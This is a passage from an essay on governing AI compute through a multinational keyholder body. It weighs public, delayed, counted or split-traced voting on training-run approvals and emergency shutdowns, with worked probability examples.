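Davidad, the researcher who developed the original idea, comes closer to the question in his talk *flexHEG*. He wants chip owners to know that the authority has no "secret lever" for shutting them down, so the policies that restrict chips must be public to some extent. Publishing the policies would tell people which rules apply to their chips but not who voted for those rules.

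Whether to hide a keyholder's vote from her government depends on whether she should represent her state at all. In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie consider giving each state several representatives who could vote differently, but expect states to have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc. If a keyholder is only a delegate, her government is entitled to instruct her and check that she obeyed, so hiding her vote from it would defeat the purpose of her job. Secrecy against national pressure makes sense only if she is supposed to use her own judgement, and the body's founders would need to write that into its rules.

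### How close such a body is

No keyholder body for AI compute exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include approval by an authority before training. That authority could be a single regulator, so those four don't necessarily call for several keyholders.

The hardware is unfinished too. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and that an early prototype worked in a demonstration that month. But the post also says that the technology is not ready for deployment and that there are no active projects. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop suitable chips and another four years for them to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all.

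A keyholder body could also lose its importance, however good its voting rule, if developers no longer needed large clusters and could use chips outside its control. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a developer might spread the training of a dangerous model across several clusters, each small enough to escape the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities using more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

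### Who decides inside AI companies

For now, AI companies decide for themselves whether to start a large training run. According to Ansari, the European, American and British approaches all relied on companies to report how much computing power they used, and none had an independent technical way to check.

Companies have internal procedures that deal mainly with dangerous abilities and the safeguards they require. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal safety group makes recommendations, leaders decide, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy that year gave the main decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Neither document committed the company to publishing how each person advised or voted.

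Both companies publish safety reports about models they release, so outsiders can read each company's reasons, much as they can read a joint judgment from the EU court, but they don't learn who inside the company disagreed. Unlike the court, each company is judging its own product.

### One training run under four rules

Suppose nine keyholders come from nine different states, and a company needs six approvals to use a large cluster for four months. The company's home state wants the run to go ahead and privately tells its keyholder that it will end her career if she refuses. She refuses anyway because she thinks the company's safety tests are inadequate, but the body approves the run 6 to 3. One of the six who approved took a bribe from the company.

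Before the vote, her state thought there was a 50% chance that she would refuse, and a 30% chance for each of the other eight. We assume they decide independently. The tracing system in the last row splits its key among five tracers, any three of whom can identify who approved.

| What the body discloses | What her state learns | What the public learns | How someone could find the corrupt approval |
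|---|---|---|---|
| Names at once | She refused | All nine votes | Compare votes with payments immediately |
| The result now, names in ten years | A 41% chance that she refused, then certainty | The result now, all nine votes in ten years | Give an inspector early access, or wait |
| The bare count | A 54% chance that she refused | Three people refused | Follow the money, with no record of the suspect's vote |
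| A threshold result with split tracing | A 41% chance that she refused, unless it reaches three tracers | At least six people approved | Have three tracers identify the approvers |

The state estimates the chance that she refused by comparing how likely the group's decision was under each vote she could have cast. If she refuses, the group approves only if at least six of the other eight do, which happens 55.2% of the time. If she approves, at least five of the others must approve, which happens 80.6% of the time. The state initially considered her refusal and approval equally likely, so after the group approves, the chance that she refused is 0.552 ÷ (0.552 + 0.806), or 41%.

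The bare count is worse for her here. If she refused, a count of 6 to 3 requires exactly six approvals from the others, which has a probability of 29.6%. If she approved, it requires exactly five, which has a probability of 25.4%. The state's estimate that she refused therefore rises to 54%. It would have fallen to 23% after an 8 to 1 vote, so she can't know in advance whether publishing the count will protect her.

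Her state has little reason to punish her if the body approves. It would be angrier if the body refused, and that result alone would raise its estimate of the chance that she voted to refuse to 70%. Suppose it punishes her whenever the body refuses, without trying to find out how she voted. Voting to refuse then raises her chance of punishment from 19% to 45%, because it makes a refusal by the body more likely. Under named votes, it raises that chance from zero to 100%. Hiding the votes therefore cuts the effect of her vote on her chance of punishment by about three-quarters, but a state could make up for that by threatening a much harsher punishment.

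These estimates assume that she can't prove how she voted and that her state can't take her key or replace her before the vote. A state that can replace her doesn't need to know how she votes, because it can choose someone more obedient.

### Opening the record without exposing everyone

Delayed names and split tracing give her state the same information at first, but they depend on different people. With delayed names, somebody must guard a complete list for ten years. With split tracing, the state has to corrupt three of the five tracers. If it has an independent 20% chance of corrupting each one, it succeeds about 6% of the time, compared with 20% if one person guards the list.

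That advantage disappears if three tracers live under the same government. Splitting the key could also cause an honest investigation to fail. If each tracer has a 10% chance of being unavailable, fewer than three will be available about 1% of the time.

The state might also try to use the tracers legally, by accusing a keyholder of bribery and asking the tracers to identify everyone who approved. The list of six names would show that its own national hadn't approved. The tracers could reduce this danger by telling an independent inspector only whether the accused keyholder had approved, and the inspector would need some evidence, such as an unexplained payment, before asking. The tracers would still see the full list.

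A bare count doesn't help an inspector in this way. If the inspector discovers a payment and no record of individual votes exists, the count shows only that the suspect had a six in nine chance of having voted to approve. The body could keep a sealed list of votes alongside the published count, but it would then have to guard that list, just as it would have to guard names due for later publication.

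### If harm comes before the names

A model could cause serious harm long before a ten-year delay ends. If the training run took four months and the company released the model two months later, the names would stay secret for another nine and a half years. If the body considered ten requests a year, it would decide about 95 more in that time. The public could not use the names to remove a careless keyholder while she was still making those decisions.

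A shorter delay would help, but it would also expose keyholders to governments that were still angry about the vote. A body could instead release the names early if an independent inquiry found that an approved run had caused serious harm. This would mainly embarrass the people who had approved the run. The keyholder who had resisted her government would be named when her judgement looked best, and that government might find it awkward to punish her.

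Such a rule would be less help to someone who refused a run that turned out to be harmless, since no inquiry would open that vote. People could also dispute what counts as serious harm, or whether the model caused it. And because the rule would take effect only after the harm, it would help people choose better keyholders for later decisions but could not undo the first one.

### Refusals

A company can usually apply again after a refusal, while an approved run may do damage that nobody can reverse. But each new application gives a dangerous request another chance of approval. If the body has a 10% chance of approving it each time, independently of earlier votes, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 41%. Keyholders therefore need to know why their colleagues refused earlier versions, and the body may need to limit repeat applications.

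Publishing the names of those who voted no would help the company's home state prepare for the next attempt. After a 5 to 4 vote in favour, one short of the six needed, the state would need to change only one mind and would know which four people to approach. This is a stronger reason to hide names than any that applies after an approval, when the state already has what it wants.

Secrecy can also hide a corrupt refusal. An inspector couldn't detect one by tracing only approvals, and would need a record of all nine ballots. Requiring signed reasons, kept from the public for a time, would also help, because a bribed keyholder would have to explain her refusal to someone who could check her explanation against the technical evidence.

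The body could tell silence from refusal by requiring every keyholder to send a ballot by a deadline. If a ballot were missing, someone would check whether the keyholder was ill, threatened or trying to avoid responsibility.

### Emergency shutdowns

Stopping a run that has already started is harder than refusing permission to start one, because the owner controls what information reaches the chips and could block an order to stop. To prevent this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* both propose chips that stop unless someone keeps authorizing them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes using licence renewal as a pause button.

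If each renewal needs six votes out of nine, any four keyholders can stop a run by refusing to sign. If six votes were needed to shut a run down instead, four keyholders could keep a dangerous one going. The renewal rule therefore favours caution, but it also lets four keyholders halt a useful cluster and demand concessions.

Illness and poor communications matter more in an emergency. Suppose each of the nine keyholders has an 80% chance of being reachable within an hour. Fewer than six will be reachable about 9% of the time. When that happens, the run continues if a shutdown needs six votes and stops if a renewal needs six votes, even if all nine want the opposite.

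The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal to renew it takes effect. If a licence lasts 30 days and the danger appears on the second day, the chips can keep running for another 28. Davidad wants chips to receive new policies about every ten minutes, partly to deal with emergencies. A licence that short would stop the chips within ten minutes but would need 144 renewals a day, too many for people to consider individually. Keyholders would have to let software renew the licence automatically until enough of them objected, and whoever controlled that software could become more powerful than any keyholder. The body could avoid such short licences if inspectors at the site could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as a reliable last resort for supervised facilities.

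Another danger of secret renewals is that a few states could evade stricter rules they have signed. Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which all the approving states sign such rules, but a few also secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. If those few have enough signatures for an extension, the chips using the old rules can't detect that newer ones exist. One remedy is to require more signatures. Another is to keep each state's signing key in a device that numbers every authorization and prevents the state from signing two that conflict. Either way, other members need to know that an extension exists, even if the public doesn't know who approved it.

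A ten-year delay is least suitable for emergency votes, because the same keyholders may have to decide again within hours. An inspector could immediately check their ballots for signs of threats or bribery while the names stayed secret from the public. Under the renewal rule, the inspector could also ask the tracers to identify who had authorized a dangerous run to continue.
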